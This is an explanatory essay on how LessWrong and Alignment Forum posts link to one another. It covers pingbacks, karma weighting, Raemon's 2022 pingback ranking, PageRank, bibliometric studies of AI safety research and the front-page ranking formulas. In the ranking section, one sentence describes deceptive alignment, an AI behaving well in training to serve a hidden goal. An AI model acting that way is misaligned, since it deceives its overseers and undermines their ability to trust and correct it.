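# How alignment forum posts cite and build on earlier work

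## The forums and how their posts refer to one another

AI alignment is the study of how to get AI systems to act as the people who build and use them intend. Much of the field's research appears as posts on two connected websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. A post can be a half-page conjecture or the full write-up of an experiment. Posts normally cite earlier work with a hyperlink in the middle of a sentence, rather than with a reference listed at the end, as in a journal article. Over the years, these links have formed a rough record of who built on whom. How well that record works depends a good deal on the two sites' software.

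### Two sites on one database

LessWrong is the older and larger of the two forums. *LessWrong FAQ* (Ruby, 2019) traces it to Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Eliezer Yudkowsky and others began writing in 2006 about how to hold truer beliefs. Yudkowsky started LessWrong in 2009 and seeded it with daily essays. He also co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit. LessWrong's official subject is human rationality, but the essays also drew in many people who cared about AI, and AI remains a common topic there. Anyone can open an account and post on practically any topic, though moderators review new users' submissions and can reject them. The moderators now have more to review. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs both sites, reported in December 2025 that the volume of new content had more than tripled and that much of it broke the site's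 policy on AI-generated text.

The Alignment Forum replaced a smaller site, the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. Agent foundations is the school of alignment research that studies the mathematical theory of reasoning agents, and by 2018 the people behind the old site wanted to include researchers from other schools in the discussion. They also found that the site's design made it hard to maintain and hard for new researchers to join. In *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, they and the LessWrong team presented a replacement that ran on LessWrong's code. The beta opened on 10 July 2018 and the official launch followed on 29 October, according to *AI Alignment Forum*, an encyclopedia entry hosted on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

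The Alignment Forum's founders wanted specialists to be able to talk without explaining the basics each time, but they also wanted newcomers to have somewhere to learn and show what they could do. MIRI's *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (2018) describes their solution, which was automatic cross-posting. Every post or comment on the Forum also appears on LessWrong, where anyone with an account can reply, while only members can reply on the Forum itself. In the other direction, members choose which LessWrong posts and comments to promote to the Forum. One reply to the beta announcement objected to the arrangement's "explicit status stratification".

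In August 2021, when the team published *Welcome & FAQ!*, the Forum had about 50 to 100 members, who could post without review. Working professionally on alignment was not enough to qualify for membership. *Welcome & FAQ!* also announced that non-members could now submit posts directly, and that moderators would accept or reject each one within three days, giving at least a sentence of explanation for a rejection. Submitted posts appear on LessWrong before the decision, and moderators can use the reaction there to help them decide. Every Alignment Forum post is therefore also on LessWrong, but most LessWrong posts never reach the Forum.

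The team hoped the Forum would become "the archive and library of the field". They argued that journals and conferences might once have been the best way to get researchers talking, but that a well-designed forum offers immediate publication, easy sharing by link and ratings from many readers, which they likened to "peer review" (their quotation marks). It's less clear that the first users came for a library. During the beta, the team asked 34 of them how often they wanted to see various kinds of post, on a scale from 1 (once a year) to 5 (a third of everything they see). New theoretical research averaged 4.4, new machine-learning research 4.2, and posts that explain or summarise research already discussed 3.7. The sample is tiny and the gap isn't huge, but these users wanted to see new research more often than explanations or summaries of earlier work.

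The Forum's operators once considered renaming it, starting a broader forum, or closing it and letting others fill the gap. One of them explained in a discussion of moderation that nearly everyone in alignment had read Yudkowsky's essays when the Forum began, but that the field had since grown beyond those readers. The Forum has stayed open. In November 2026 its About page, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, still had its 2021 text, including a reading list that users had been calling outdated for years. New posts have kept arriving, among them *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of recent papers. Lack of money has been a more pressing threat. Lightcone Infrastructure expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million for 2026. By June, its *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed that it had raised $1,457,155 of its $2 million goal, about $57,000 more than that minimum.

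### Posts, comments, quick takes and sequences

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the resulting score is called karma. A user's karma is the total karma of everything they have written, and votes from users with more karma count for more. Alignment Forum posts and comments also have a second score, marked with the Greek letter omega, which counts only votes from people with voting rights on the Forum. The beta's designers wanted a score that better reflected technical researchers' opinions.

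The post is the standard unit, with its own page, title, author and date. Comments appear below it in nested threads and can be long and technical.

The quick take, formerly called shortform, falls between the two. Raemon began it as an experiment in *Raemon's Shortform* (2017), using the comment section of a single post for "short, sometimes-half-baked posts" that were not ready for their own page or might get worse if he wrote them up at length. The team made it an official feature in August 2019. Each user now has one page for quick takes, where only they can start a thread. A quick take is still technically a comment, as a team member confirmed in the discussion of *LW Team Updates* (2019).

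The site handles links in comments differently from links in posts, which matters because some of the most popular writing on the site consists of comments. For example, in November 2026 *Charbel-Raphaël's Shortform* (Charbel-Raphaël, 2025) had 7 karma and an omega score of 4, while individual quick takes on the page had 315, 184, 159 and 152 karma.

A sequence is an ordered set of posts. Any user can create one, and authors use them for arguments too long or intricate for a single post. The Alignment Forum launched with three sequences, each on a different major approach to the field. One of these, *Embedded Agency*, by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI, is still the first listed in the Forum's guide for newcomers.

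### What happens when one post links to another

An author links to an earlier post by selecting a few words in the editor and attaching the post's address. The address contains a string of seventeen letters and digits that identifies the post, followed by words from its title. For example, the LessWrong team published monthly updates about the site in the autumn of 2019, and the October update linked to the September one.

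The software then checks the new post for links to other posts on the site. When it finds one, it adds an entry for the new post, called a pingback, to a list at the bottom of the older post's page. On the page for *LW Team Updates September 2019* (Ruby, 2019), this list appears under the heading "Mentioned in" and shows the title of the October update with its karma, 30. Readers of the September post can therefore find a later post that links to it, whereas a printed paper's bibliography lists only earlier work.

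The term "pingback" is older than the LessWrong feature. In the early 2000s, a pingback was a message that one blog's software sent to another's after linking to it, and the receiving blog kept a list of these links. Willison (2002), in *Pingback supported again*, described adding a function to his own server that would return every page registered as linking to a given entry. LessWrong uses the term more narrowly, for links between posts on its own site, which its software lists.

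The LessWrong team announced pingbacks in November 2019 and told users that the word was "equivalent to 'cited by'". At first, only people who had switched on experimental features could see them. The team warned that many pingback lists were incomplete because the software did not yet recognise all the address formats LessWrong had used over the years, so links in some older formats were missing. They promised to fix this before general release.

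Users soon found a second gap. The list stopped at five entries, the five with the most karma, and nothing on the page told the reader that there were more. The team knew about the limit and agreed that hiding it was bad. The explanation turned up on the EA Forum, which ran on the same code at the time and had just introduced the same feature. In the comments under Gertler (2019), in *Forum update*, a developer first confirmed the limit, to his own surprise, and then reported back that the list should have had a "Load more" button, which would also have shown the total. (The two sites have since been drifting apart. *EA Forum Update*, from June 2026, announced that the EA Forum was moving to a new codebase, so its feature notes are no longer a safe guide to LessWrong's.)

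Pingbacks are now generally available, and readers can see them without an account or a special setting. That suggests the team dealt with the old addresses as promised, although readers can't tell from a list of pingbacks whether any are missing. The current heading, "Mentioned in", is a much weaker claim than "cited by".

Hover previews help the reader in the other direction, from the new post to the old one. A small circle beside a link marks a target on the same site, and a reader who rests the cursor there sees a preview of that post. Gertler announced in November 2019 that the EA Forum was turning these previews on for everyone. LessWrong shows similar boxes over the titles in its lists of posts, with an excerpt and an estimated reading time. Previews make a brief link easier to understand, but they are not available in a printout.

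Authors, however, do not seem to be notified when someone links to their posts. A user asked for this feature while pingbacks were still experimental, after finding two links to their own posts by accident. A team member agreed that it should be added as soon as possible after the full release. A couple of years later, a reader asked whether it existed. *LessWrong FAQ* describes notifications for replies, private messages and new posts, but not for links. If someone criticizes an author's argument in a separate post, the author may find out only by scrolling to the bottom of their own old post, unless the critic also leaves a comment or contacts them.

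### What the record leaves out

Pingbacks did not at first cover links made in comments or shortform, as a user pointed out under Gertler's announcement. A quick take with hundreds of karma could therefore rest entirely on an earlier post without being listed on that post's page. GreaterWrong, an alternative website for reading the same content, keeps a fuller list. Its copy of *LessWrong FAQ* ends with 44 incoming links, 34 from posts and ten from comments, one of them on the EA Forum.

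Links from elsewhere are a larger omission. If a conference paper cites a LessWrong post, or an outside blogger discusses it at length, the post's page shows no sign of either. The old blog protocol would at least have detected the blogger's link. The software also misses any mention without a hyperlink, wherever it occurs, even one that human readers would recognize as a credit, such as "as Christiano has argued" for Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher.

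Pingbacks don't record why an author linked to a post. The author may be building on it, refuting it, defining a term or making a joke, and the resulting pingbacks all look alike. Of the 34 posts in the FAQ's list on GreaterWrong, 28 are "open and welcome" threads, which the site runs regularly to greet newcomers and which presumably link to the FAQ as a matter of routine. The list also includes the FAQ itself and, in the same format, a puzzle about the internal workings of language models. The FAQ's pingback count would therefore mostly measure how many welcome threads the site has held, although the user who asked about comments in 2019 also thought that pingbacks could be a "proxy-measure for the usefulness of a post, similar to academic citations".

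A link also gives less information than an entry in a reference list. The entry normally includes the author, title, date and a stable identifier, which is a code that keeps pointing to the same work even if the website hosting it moves. A bare link gives only an address and the words the author attached it to. *Prosaic AI alignment* (Morgan S, 2026), a LessWrong post from November 2026, opens with three such links in quick succession. The post looks back at an essay Christiano published exactly ten years earlier on aligning advanced AI built with known methods.

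The first link goes to that essay on Christiano's own blog, and the sentence around it gives the author's name, the title and the date (as "a decade ago today"), but no identifier. The second goes to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and the sentence gives only the title. A reference list would have added the year, 2016, and the six authors. One of them is Christiano, which is fairly relevant because the post calls both texts foundational. The third link, on the words "prosaic alignment paradigm", goes to a page of LessWrong's wiki. None of the three links points to a post on the site, so this opening produces no pingback, even though it explicitly acknowledges two founding texts.

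Readers who follow a link to a LessWrong post can find most of the missing citation details there, since the author, title and date are at the top of the page. The page also has hidden "citation_author" and "citation_title" tags, of the kind that academic search engines and reference managers read, but no matching tag for the date. The address is the weak point because it identifies the post only as long as the site keeps it working, and LessWrong has already changed its address format often enough to cause problems in its own software.

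In formal research, a citation credits the person who had the idea or did the work. It also lets readers check a claim against its source and lets authors show where new work departs from earlier work. Readers follow citations backward through a bibliography, and forward through an index of later papers, to find work they would not have thought to search for. Citation counts are also used in bibliometrics, the measurement of research through numbers of publications, authors and citations.

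## How often posts are linked, and what the counts leave out

Most of what we know about how many pingbacks (links from other posts) LessWrong posts get comes from a single database query. Raemon (2023) published the results on 16 December 2023 in *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*. He had wanted LessWrong to let users sort posts by incoming links for a couple of years, and the site still had no such feature when he ran the query. He wanted it mainly for the annual review, the site's yearly vote on posts at least about a year old, because he thought links might point to "hidden gems". When a user later asked which posts had the most links from other posts, someone replied with the same list and guessed that not much had changed.

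### The 2022 ranking

In *2022 (and All Time) Posts by Pingback Count*, Raemon ranked posts from 2022 by total pingback karma, which is the summed karma of everything that links to a post. *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's list of reasons to expect that very capable AI will kill everyone, came first. It had 870 karma and 158 pingbacks. The linking items had 12,484 karma in total, an average of 79 each.

The post gives the top 100. These ten rows show the range:

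| Rank | Post | Karma | Pingbacks | Total pingback karma | Average per pingback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AGI Ruin | 870 | 158 | 12,484 | 79 |
| 2 | MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy | 334 | 73 | 8,134 | 111 |
| 3 | A central AI alignment problem | 273 | 96 | 7,704 | 80 |
| 4 | Simulators | 612 | 127 | 7,699 | 61 |
| 11 | How likely is deceptive alignment? | 101 | 47 | 2,907 | 62 |
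| 26 | Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer | 862 | 27 | 1,836 | 68 |
| 61 | Contra shard theory | 101 | 6 | 1,073 | 179 |
| 80 | It's Probably Not Lithium | 441 | 5 | 929 | 186 |
| 97 | How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment | 87 | 27 | 845 | 31 |
| 100 | An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI | 74 | 12 | 831 | 69 |

Even among these hundred posts, a few receive a large share of the links. The hundred posts had 2,272 pingbacks in total, and the first ten had 768 of those, about a third. Half of the posts had 16 or fewer each.

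Ranking posts by the total karma of the posts that link to them gives a rather different order from ranking them by number of links. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* and *How to Diversify Conceptual Alignment* both had 27 pingbacks, but the first ranked 26th by karma and the second 97th, because the posts linking to the first had more than twice as much karma on average. *Contra shard theory*, a critique of one theory of how AI systems come to have values, ranked well above *How to Diversify* with only six pingbacks.

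A link from a post that readers valued is probably more informative than a link from one that nobody liked, which is a reason to weight links by the linking post's karma. But karma also depends on how many people saw the linking post, so the weighted total partly measures how much publicity the linking posts received.

All but two or three of the hundred posts on the list are also about AI. One reader listed 2022's top posts by karma, adjusted for the rise in scores over the years, and counted 18 of 29 as about AI. Ranking by links seems to favour AI posts much more than ranking by votes does, probably because alignment researchers write many posts on the same few problems, while a popular post about health or work habits may have no later posts that build on it.

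### Popular posts with few links, and the reverse

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is Paul Christiano's reply to *AGI Ruin*. The two posts had nearly the same karma, 862 and 870, but the reply had about a sixth as many pingbacks.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* had 47 pingbacks but only 101 karma. It discusses the possibility that an AI system behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal it is pursuing. Authors who mention this idea in passing may have linked to the post to explain it to unfamiliar readers. This is a guess, because the table doesn't record why posts were linked.

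*It's Probably Not Lithium* argues against the theory that lithium in food and water explains rising obesity. It had 441 karma and five pingbacks, or about one pingback per 100 karma. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* had 47 per 100 karma, *AGI Ruin* had 18 and *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* had 3.

These are extreme cases, picked to show how far karma and links can diverge. Across all hundred posts, the two are somewhat related. The ten posts with the most karma had a median of 25 pingbacks, while the 35 posts with less than 100 karma had a median of 12. But four of the top ten had fewer than 20 links, and one of the low-karma posts had 36.

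### Why the top hundred can't answer the larger questions

Raemon's list of the top hundred posts from 2022 can't show what share of posts are never linked, because every post on it had at least five pingbacks. It also covers a small part of the site. *lesswrong 260509*, a copy of LessWrong's public posts made in May 2026 and posted on the data-sharing site Hugging Face, contains 45,933 posts going back to 2005. That averages more than two thousand a year, so a hundred posts are at most a few per cent of a typical year's output. The list doesn't show how often the other posts from 2022 were linked.

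The list also can't show how strongly karma correlates with links across all posts. A post needed at least 831 total pingback karma to be included, and a post with 20 karma could reach that only if other people (or its author) linked to it unusually often or from unusually popular posts. Typical posts with 20 karma, which have perhaps one link or none, are missing. A correlation computed from the hundred posts on the list would therefore probably be weaker than the one in the full data.

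The entry requirement can also favor a single link from a high-karma post over many links from low-karma posts. A post with 40 links from posts with 20 karma each would have a total of 800 and miss the list, while a post linked only from *AGI Ruin* would have a total of 870 and rank about 92nd. No post got in with a single link, but four got in with only five.

Older posts also had more time to attract links. A post from January 2022 had almost two years before the query, while one from late December 2022 had less than one. This difference matters more in the lower half of the list, where a handful of extra links could move a post 20 places, than for *AGI Ruin*, which leads by thousands.

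### Self-links

The query's counts included self-links, which are links from an author's later posts to their own earlier posts, and readers noticed right away. One author commented that the list would look pretty different without self-links and that their own posts would probably all drop off it.

Parts of a series naturally refer to one another, which could account for many of the pingbacks in the table. Nine of the hundred posts belong to one series, *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*, which has 15 numbered parts. The nine had unremarkable karma, between 42 and 146 each, but 203 pingbacks in total. If each of the other 14 parts linked to Part 12, they would account for all but one of its 15 pingbacks. Part 3 had 36 pingbacks, so at least 22 must have come from outside the series, though some of those may have come from other posts by the same author. The table doesn't record which posts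 did the linking, so links within the series could account for far fewer pingbacks than these figures allow.

Raemon replied that he would add a column without self-links if he had time. He also defended the existing measure, arguing that if your follow-up work earned a lot of karma, that was a useful sign about the original post "even if you quote yourself liberally". This seems fair for his purpose, since someone looking for neglected posts might well want to know that a 57-karma post led to work readers later valued. But self-links don't show that any other researcher found the post useful, which is what people usually want to learn from a citation count.

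Self-links are hardest to judge when several related posts make the list together. Four posts on "conditioning" generative models, which means getting safe and useful predictions from a language model by choosing what it conditions on, made the list with only 18, 24, 31 and 56 karma. Each had between five and 11 pingbacks, from posts that averaged over 100 karma. One or two popular posts linking to all four would produce that pattern, and those could be the same author's later summary of the work or someone else's endorsement of it.

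### A PageRank-style score

Another reader suggested that the team compute "a kind of Page Rank" for posts. PageRank, the method Google's founders devised for ranking web pages, gives a link more weight when the linking page has valuable incoming links itself, and less when that page links to many others.

The difference is easiest to see in the formulas. Write k(j) for the karma of post j. The total pingback karma of post i is then

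T(i) = Σ k(j),

where the sum runs over every item j that links to i. The PageRank of post i is

PR(i) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(j)/L(j),

with the sum again over the posts that link to i. N is the number of posts in the network, L(j) is the number of posts that j links to, and d is a constant, usually 0.85. The first term gives every post the same small starting score. The second adds a share of the score of each linking post. Since every score depends on other scores, a computer starts with equal scores and recalculates until they settle. Posts with no outgoing links need a special rule, and the usual one spreads their score evenly over the whole network.

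Suppose a monthly digest has 300 karma and links to 30 posts, and a technical post has 60 karma and links to two. Each link from the digest adds 300 to a post's total pingback karma, and each link from the technical post adds 60, a fifth as much. If nobody has linked to either the digest or the technical post, both have only the starting score under PageRank. The digest then passes on 0.85/30 of that score to each post it links to, or about 0.03, and the technical post passes on 0.85/2, or about 0.43, so a link from the technical post counts 15 times as much as one from the digest.

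PageRank also gives posts credit for indirect links. If ten posts link only to post B, and B links only to post A, then A gets a high score from a single incoming link. That would suit a field where someone introduces an idea in an obscure post, someone else explains it better, and everybody afterwards links to the explanation.

PageRank would not fix the self-link problem, though, and could make it worse. Suppose two posts by the same author link to each other and to nothing else. Each one's score is the starting score plus 0.85 of the other's, so both end up with 1/0.15, or about 6.7, times the starting score, even if no other post links to them. "Next post" and "previous post" links often create such loops. Anyone computing PageRank for LessWrong would want to delete links between posts by the same author first.

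Scores would also tend to flow towards the oldest posts, because links point backwards in time, apart from those loops and the links that authors add by editing old posts. A 2022 post should be compared with other 2022 posts, not with Yudkowsky's essays from 2009. The formula above also ignores votes. A version that used both links and votes could replace the equal starting scores with scores proportional to each post's karma.

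Nobody seems to have published PageRank scores for posts on either forum. The closest thing is Matt Brooks's ranking of EA Forum authors. He built a network from the forum's posts and comments from 2024 and 2025, counting each comment as a link from the commenter to the post's author. Toby Tremlett, who runs the forum's content, ranked first. Vasco Grilo, another outlier, scored 8.9 times as high as the author in 37th place. The ranking measures whose posts draw comments, so an author whose work others build on without commenting would rank low.

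### What the studies of the field counted

Researchers have also tried to measure AI safety research as a whole using bibliometrics. Most of them studied papers, which have tidy records of authors, dates and venues, and mentioned the forums only among the limitations.

For *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on topics such as interpretability, fairness and value alignment. They adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. Their counts show strong growth, most of it from interpretability. But it's a stretch to equate this field with the one on the Alignment Forum, since the journal with the most technical papers in their results was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and "fuzzy systems" was among the most frequent keywords.

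They acknowledged that they were missing a considerable amount of interesting research that appears only as preprints or in blogs and the comments under them. They wrote that publishing this way "makes idea sharing harder and reinventing more likely", but they offered no measurement to support this, and it's not obvious how their databases could have supplied one. They took their own division of technical safety into three parts from a blog post by DeepMind's safety researchers.

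Later the same year, Riedel and Deibel released a database on the safety of transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society on a very large scale. They aimed to include all the conventionally formatted research that safety organisations had produced from 2016 to 2020, about 360 items. The database also held roughly 570 other items, including some blog posts, but they did not try to make this part complete. They therefore reasonably left web content such as blog posts out of their analysis, so their tables of the most cited work contain no forum posts, however influential.

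Riedel and Deibel took their citation counts from Google Scholar, but they called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive" and said that citations measure, at best, how much people discuss a paper. The same objection applies to pingbacks. In the comments, a reader asked whether a machine-readable citation system on the Alignment Forum would help. Riedel and Deibel, who compiled the database, had already been asking organisations to publish machine-readable bibliographies.

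Their data showed an apparent drop in technical safety research in 2020. The explanations they considered included the pandemic, missing papers and a move towards blog posts. *Understanding AI alignment research* (Kirchner, Smith and colleagues, 2022) gives some reason to favour missing papers. Kirchner and colleagues added newer papers by hand to Riedel and Deibel's collection and found that the number on arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science, fell steeply after 2019. They suspected a gap in their data, so they trained a classifier to recognise alignment papers and ran it on everything in arXiv's AI section. Once they included the papers it found, the number of alignment preprints grew as fast as the number of Alignment Forum posts. The classifier was only moderately accurate and may have let in papers on other subjects, but a real collapse in research looks unlikely.

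Kirchner and colleagues also came closest to studying the forum itself. They collected 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 arXiv papers on alignment, and compared their contents. A language model converted each item's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, with similar numbers for texts on similar subjects. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the first two to five paragraphs. They then reduced the 768 numbers to two to plot every item on a map, and used an algorithm to divide the items into five clusters.

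Work in the alignment foundations, value alignment and AI governance clusters appeared mostly on the forum. Work in the two more applied clusters, on aligning agents and on aligning tools such as language models, appeared mostly on arXiv. The map showed no sharp border between forum and arXiv work. The researchers acknowledged that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective, but the division between theory and applied work matches what most people in the field would have said.

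Kirchner and colleagues did not count or otherwise use the links in the 2,138 forum posts they studied. They compared the texts, and similar texts may come from authors who read each other closely or from authors who have never heard of each other, so similarity alone can't distinguish influence from reinvention. The study did use citations between papers, in two places. To train the classifier, it took the 1,679 arXiv papers cited by its 707 alignment papers as examples of ordinary AI research. SPECTER, the language model behind the map, was also trained on citations to group related papers.

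Of the 988 items in the study's alignment foundations cluster, the five most prolific authors had 444 between them, or 45% (somewhat less if they wrote any together). Stuart Armstrong alone had 154. So a large share of the links between theoretical posts could easily be authors linking to their own work.

More recent studies have mostly returned to analyzing papers. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reviews peer-reviewed research and leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, though it says a comprehensive analysis would include a detailed study of their content. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps co-authorship of papers, using author and venue records rather than citations. A co-authorship network would miss most of the forum's activity even if it included posts, because so many posts have a single author. That paper's reference list includes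 one Alignment Forum post, with the forum listed as the author.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, went beyond counting papers and looked at whether anyone had checked them. He plans to examine at least 30 alignment papers, with two people coding each one independently. So far he has reported on a pilot of ten, which he coded alone. None of the ten cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team test of its central claim. (Nine of the ten did discuss their limitations properly, which is a better result than one might have feared.)

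Ten papers is a very small sample, and Navaie reports a 95% confidence interval of 0 to 27.8%. The upper limit comes from the Wilson formula, which simplifies to z²/(n + z²) when there are zero cases out of n. With z = 1.96 and n = 10, this is 3.8416/13.8416. He concludes that independent verification "cannot be common", although the upper limit is more than one paper in four. If the full sample of 30 also turned up no cases, the limit would fall to about 11%.

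A more basic problem is that Navaie looked for verification inside the papers themselves. Most replications come after publication, and the original paper can't cite them unless its authors revise it. To find them, a researcher would have to look at later work that cites the paper, which is the kind of link that pingbacks record. The pilot also covers only papers, so its results don't show whether forum posts are better or worse in this respect.

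### Designing a better count

*lesswrong 260509* now makes a proper count of links possible. It includes the full HTML of each post, so a short program could extract every link. It also includes 906,338 comments, which the early pingback system did not cover. However, the file has no quick takes, does not mark which posts are Alignment Forum posts, lists no author for 1,510 posts, and seems to record only one author per post. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote the file's description, so a careful user would check a few of the figures in it first.

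The count should start with a random sample of posts, because a list of successful posts can't show how many posts nobody links to. A sample of about 385 would be enough to estimate the share nobody links to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence. Comparing the Alignment Forum with the rest of LessWrong would require 385 posts from each, and the list of Forum posts would have to come from the Forum itself.

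Every post should also have the same amount of time to attract links. The file ends in May 2026, so a researcher could sample posts from 2023 and count links from the 24 months after each one appeared. The researcher could date each link by the post that contains it, though this would be wrong in a few cases where an author added the link to an old post later. Karma is harder to use, because the file has only each post's score on the day of the crawl. A link may bring new readers who then vote, so a correlation between karma and links would not show which came first.

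Next, someone has to read the links and, at a minimum, separate follow-ups, which extend, test, criticise or summarise the earlier post, from passing mentions and from housekeeping, such as welcome threads and links to the next part of a series. Two people should code the same links independently and report how often they agree, as in Navaie's plan. A language model could probably do much of this coding. Alejandro Botas, who worked with Brooks on the EA Forum project, had models grade every fourth post since the start of 2024 against written rubrics. He checked the grades mainly by seeing whether they correlated with karma. Karma is one of the things under study here, so the model's coding would have to be checked against human coding instead.

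Self-links need a separate column at every stage, as do links from co-authors and from colleagues at the same organisation, where the sampler can identify them. The results could then include the share of posts with no links, the share with no links from anyone but the author, and the share with at least one follow-up by someone else. The last share would probably be by far the smallest, and it is the best of the three measures of whether researchers build on each other's posts.

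All these numbers would still need to be compared with figures for papers, since plenty of papers go uncited too. Even if 70% of posts had no follow-up by another author within two years, posts might not be doing worse than papers. The study therefore needs a matched sample of papers, each on the same topic as one of the posts and from about the same month. The text-similarity method that Kirchner and colleagues used would be a reasonable way to find the pairs. The citation index would have to give the date of each citing paper, which Riedel and Deibel's source did not. The coders would apply the same categories to citations as to links.

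A fair count should include links and citations from both posts and papers. Otherwise a post that inspired three papers would score zero, and so would a paper that people discussed only on the forum. Some posts, such as half-page conjectures, have no real equivalent among papers, and pairing them with 30-page studies would make the forum look worse than it is. The simplest remedy is to set a minimum length for the matched comparison and report shorter posts separately.

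## How karma and recency decide which posts are seen

LessWrong's home page has long favoured posts from the past few days. Upvotes move a post up the list, where more readers see it and some of them vote too. As the post ages, it moves back down. If this loop affects which posts researchers read, it may also affect which posts they link to. Some of the gap between a post with 158 pingbacks and a post with five would then be due to timing and luck.

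### From a vote to a place on the list

LessWrong users can cast normal votes or, by holding the button down, strong ones. According to LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a wiki page last edited in April 2024, a normal vote is worth one point, or two if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. A strong vote is worth one point for a new user, six for a user with 1,000 karma, ten for one with 25,000, and a maximum of 16 for anyone with 500,000. In *LessWrong FAQ*, Ruby argues for this system on the grounds that people who have earned the community's respect should have more influence than new sign-ups.

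The EA Forum also gives more voting power to users with more karma, and its users argued about this in *Vote power should scale with karma* (2025). One user thought the difference was too large, since a strong upvote was worth two points from a new user and eight from a high-karma one, and complained that a couple of heavily weighted downvotes could sink a reasonable comment. Another usually agreed with the result when a post was voted below zero, and thought weighted votes helped make moderation there sustainable.

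The site then combines a post's karma with its age. Ruby's FAQ gives the formula for the Latest Posts list as the one used by Hacker News, a technology site where people submit links and vote on them. Its simple form is

score = (points − 1)/(hours + 2)^1.8.

Subtracting 1 removes the submitter's own vote, and adding 2 keeps a brand-new post from having an enormous score. The exponent, 1.8, sets how fast posts sink. A day-old post with 100 points has a score of 99/26^1.8, or about 0.28. A post with 20 points has the same score when it is about 8.4 hours old (19/10.4^1.8), so it ranks above the day-old post if it is newer than that.

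Under this formula, almost any post will leave the top of the page within days, however good it is. To keep a score of 0.28, the older post would need 322 points when it was two days old and about 2,900 when it was a week old. *AGI Ruin*, the most-linked post of 2022, had only 870 karma a year and a half after it appeared.

Hacker News's actual ranking is a bit more complicated. For *How Hacker News ranking really works* (2013), Ken Shirriff recorded the site's top 60 stories every minute for several days and compared their order with the formula. The order fitted a version that raises (points − 1) to the power 0.8 before dividing, so extra votes count for less. With that change, the 20-point post stays ahead until it is about 10.5 hours old. Shirriff also found that penalties lowered about 20% of front-page stories, some because of their subject or website and some because they had more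 comments than votes. Stories tended to get a lot of their votes in the first hour or two, so the early hours matter even more than they would under the formula alone.

Ruby later wrote out LessWrong's own version, on the page *Thoughts on developing a frontpage Recommendation algorithm for LW* (2024), as

score = karma/(age + b)^a.

Ruby doesn't give values for a and b there, and the choice of the exponent, a, matters. If b is 2 hours, a newer post with 20 karma ties with a day-old post with 100 karma when the newer post is 8.6 hours old if a is 1.8, 6.9 hours old if a is 1.5, and 3.2 hours old if a is 1. A lower exponent keeps popular posts ranked high for longer.

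Under the same formula, one established user can delay a post's fall in the ranking by hours. Suppose a post has 5 karma, and a strong upvote from a user with 25,000 karma raises it to 15. With a at 1.8 and b at 2, the post now has the same score at 20 hours old as it would have had at ten hours old without the vote. It would take upvotes from ten new users to have the same effect.

On LessWrong too, a post's ranking depends on more than karma and age. Readers can raise or lower the ranking of any subject for themselves, and the team set a default boost for posts tagged "Rationality" or "World Modeling". Ruby says the team added this boost "when it seemed like AI content was going to eat everything". An alignment post therefore ranks slightly below a rationality post of the same age and karma, unless the reader has changed the settings.

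### When approval comes late

A post has to qualify for the latest posts list before karma and recency can help it. LessWrong's moderators review every new post and, unless it is spam, class it as either a frontpage post or a personal blogpost. According to Ruby's FAQ, frontpage posts should be broadly relevant to the site's main interests, stay relevant over time and explain rather than persuade. Personal posts can be about anything, but they appear in the latest posts only if the reader ticks a box.

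A post's age in the formula runs from publication, so a post that waits for a moderator loses some of the hours when it would rank highest. Suppose a post collects 20 points from the readers who do see personal posts, and a moderator approves it after 12 hours. By the Hacker News formula, it joins the list with about a fifth of the score it would have had with the same points at four hours old. One writer of AI safety newsletters and directories estimated that a post loses around half its karma if it misses the front page at first. This was an impression rather than a measurement, but the writer had appealed against about half a dozen such decisions over a few years.

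The LessWrong team objects that the obvious fix, starting the clock when a moderator approves the post, would overcorrect. The 20-point post from the example would join the list with an age of zero and a score of 5.5, and a four-hour-old post that went straight to the front page would need 138 points to match it. Authors might even hope for a delay. One compromise would restart the clock only for posts with too little karma to appear on the page. Another suggestion was to let authors hold a post back until a moderator had reviewed it. A member of the team agreed to think about this but doubted that it was worth complicating the publishing process. The team had more hope for software that approves posts automatically, provided its error rate came down.

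Authors act as if the hour of publication matters too. The author who appealed also wanted a way to schedule posts, because a post finished at ten in the evening often did better when published the next morning.

### Bringing older posts back onto the page

Until 2024, most readers of the home page saw much the same list of posts, nearly all of them new. Ruby thought this was a poor fit for a site meant to be timeless. Ruby argued that the most important posts for a new user were very unlikely to have all appeared in the past week or two, and that a list of recent posts also gave people a strong incentive to keep discussing the latest thing.

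The team began testing automatic recommendations that spring. The 13 May update to *LW Frontpage Experiments! (aka “Take the wheel, Shoggoth!”)* (2024) told some users that they had been randomly chosen to switch to a new list, "Enriched". Soon afterwards, Ruby announced in *Enriched tab is now the default LW Frontpage experience for logged-in users* (2024) that anyone with an account who had never chosen a tab would now see Enriched. Readers without an account still got the old list, though the team planned to switch them too.

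Half of the Enriched list comes from the old formula. The other half consists of recommendations chosen for each user. Of these recommendations, 50% must be more than a year old, 30% between 30 days and a year old, and 20% less than 30 days old. The age rule covers only the recommendations, so posts more than a year old make up about a quarter of the whole list.

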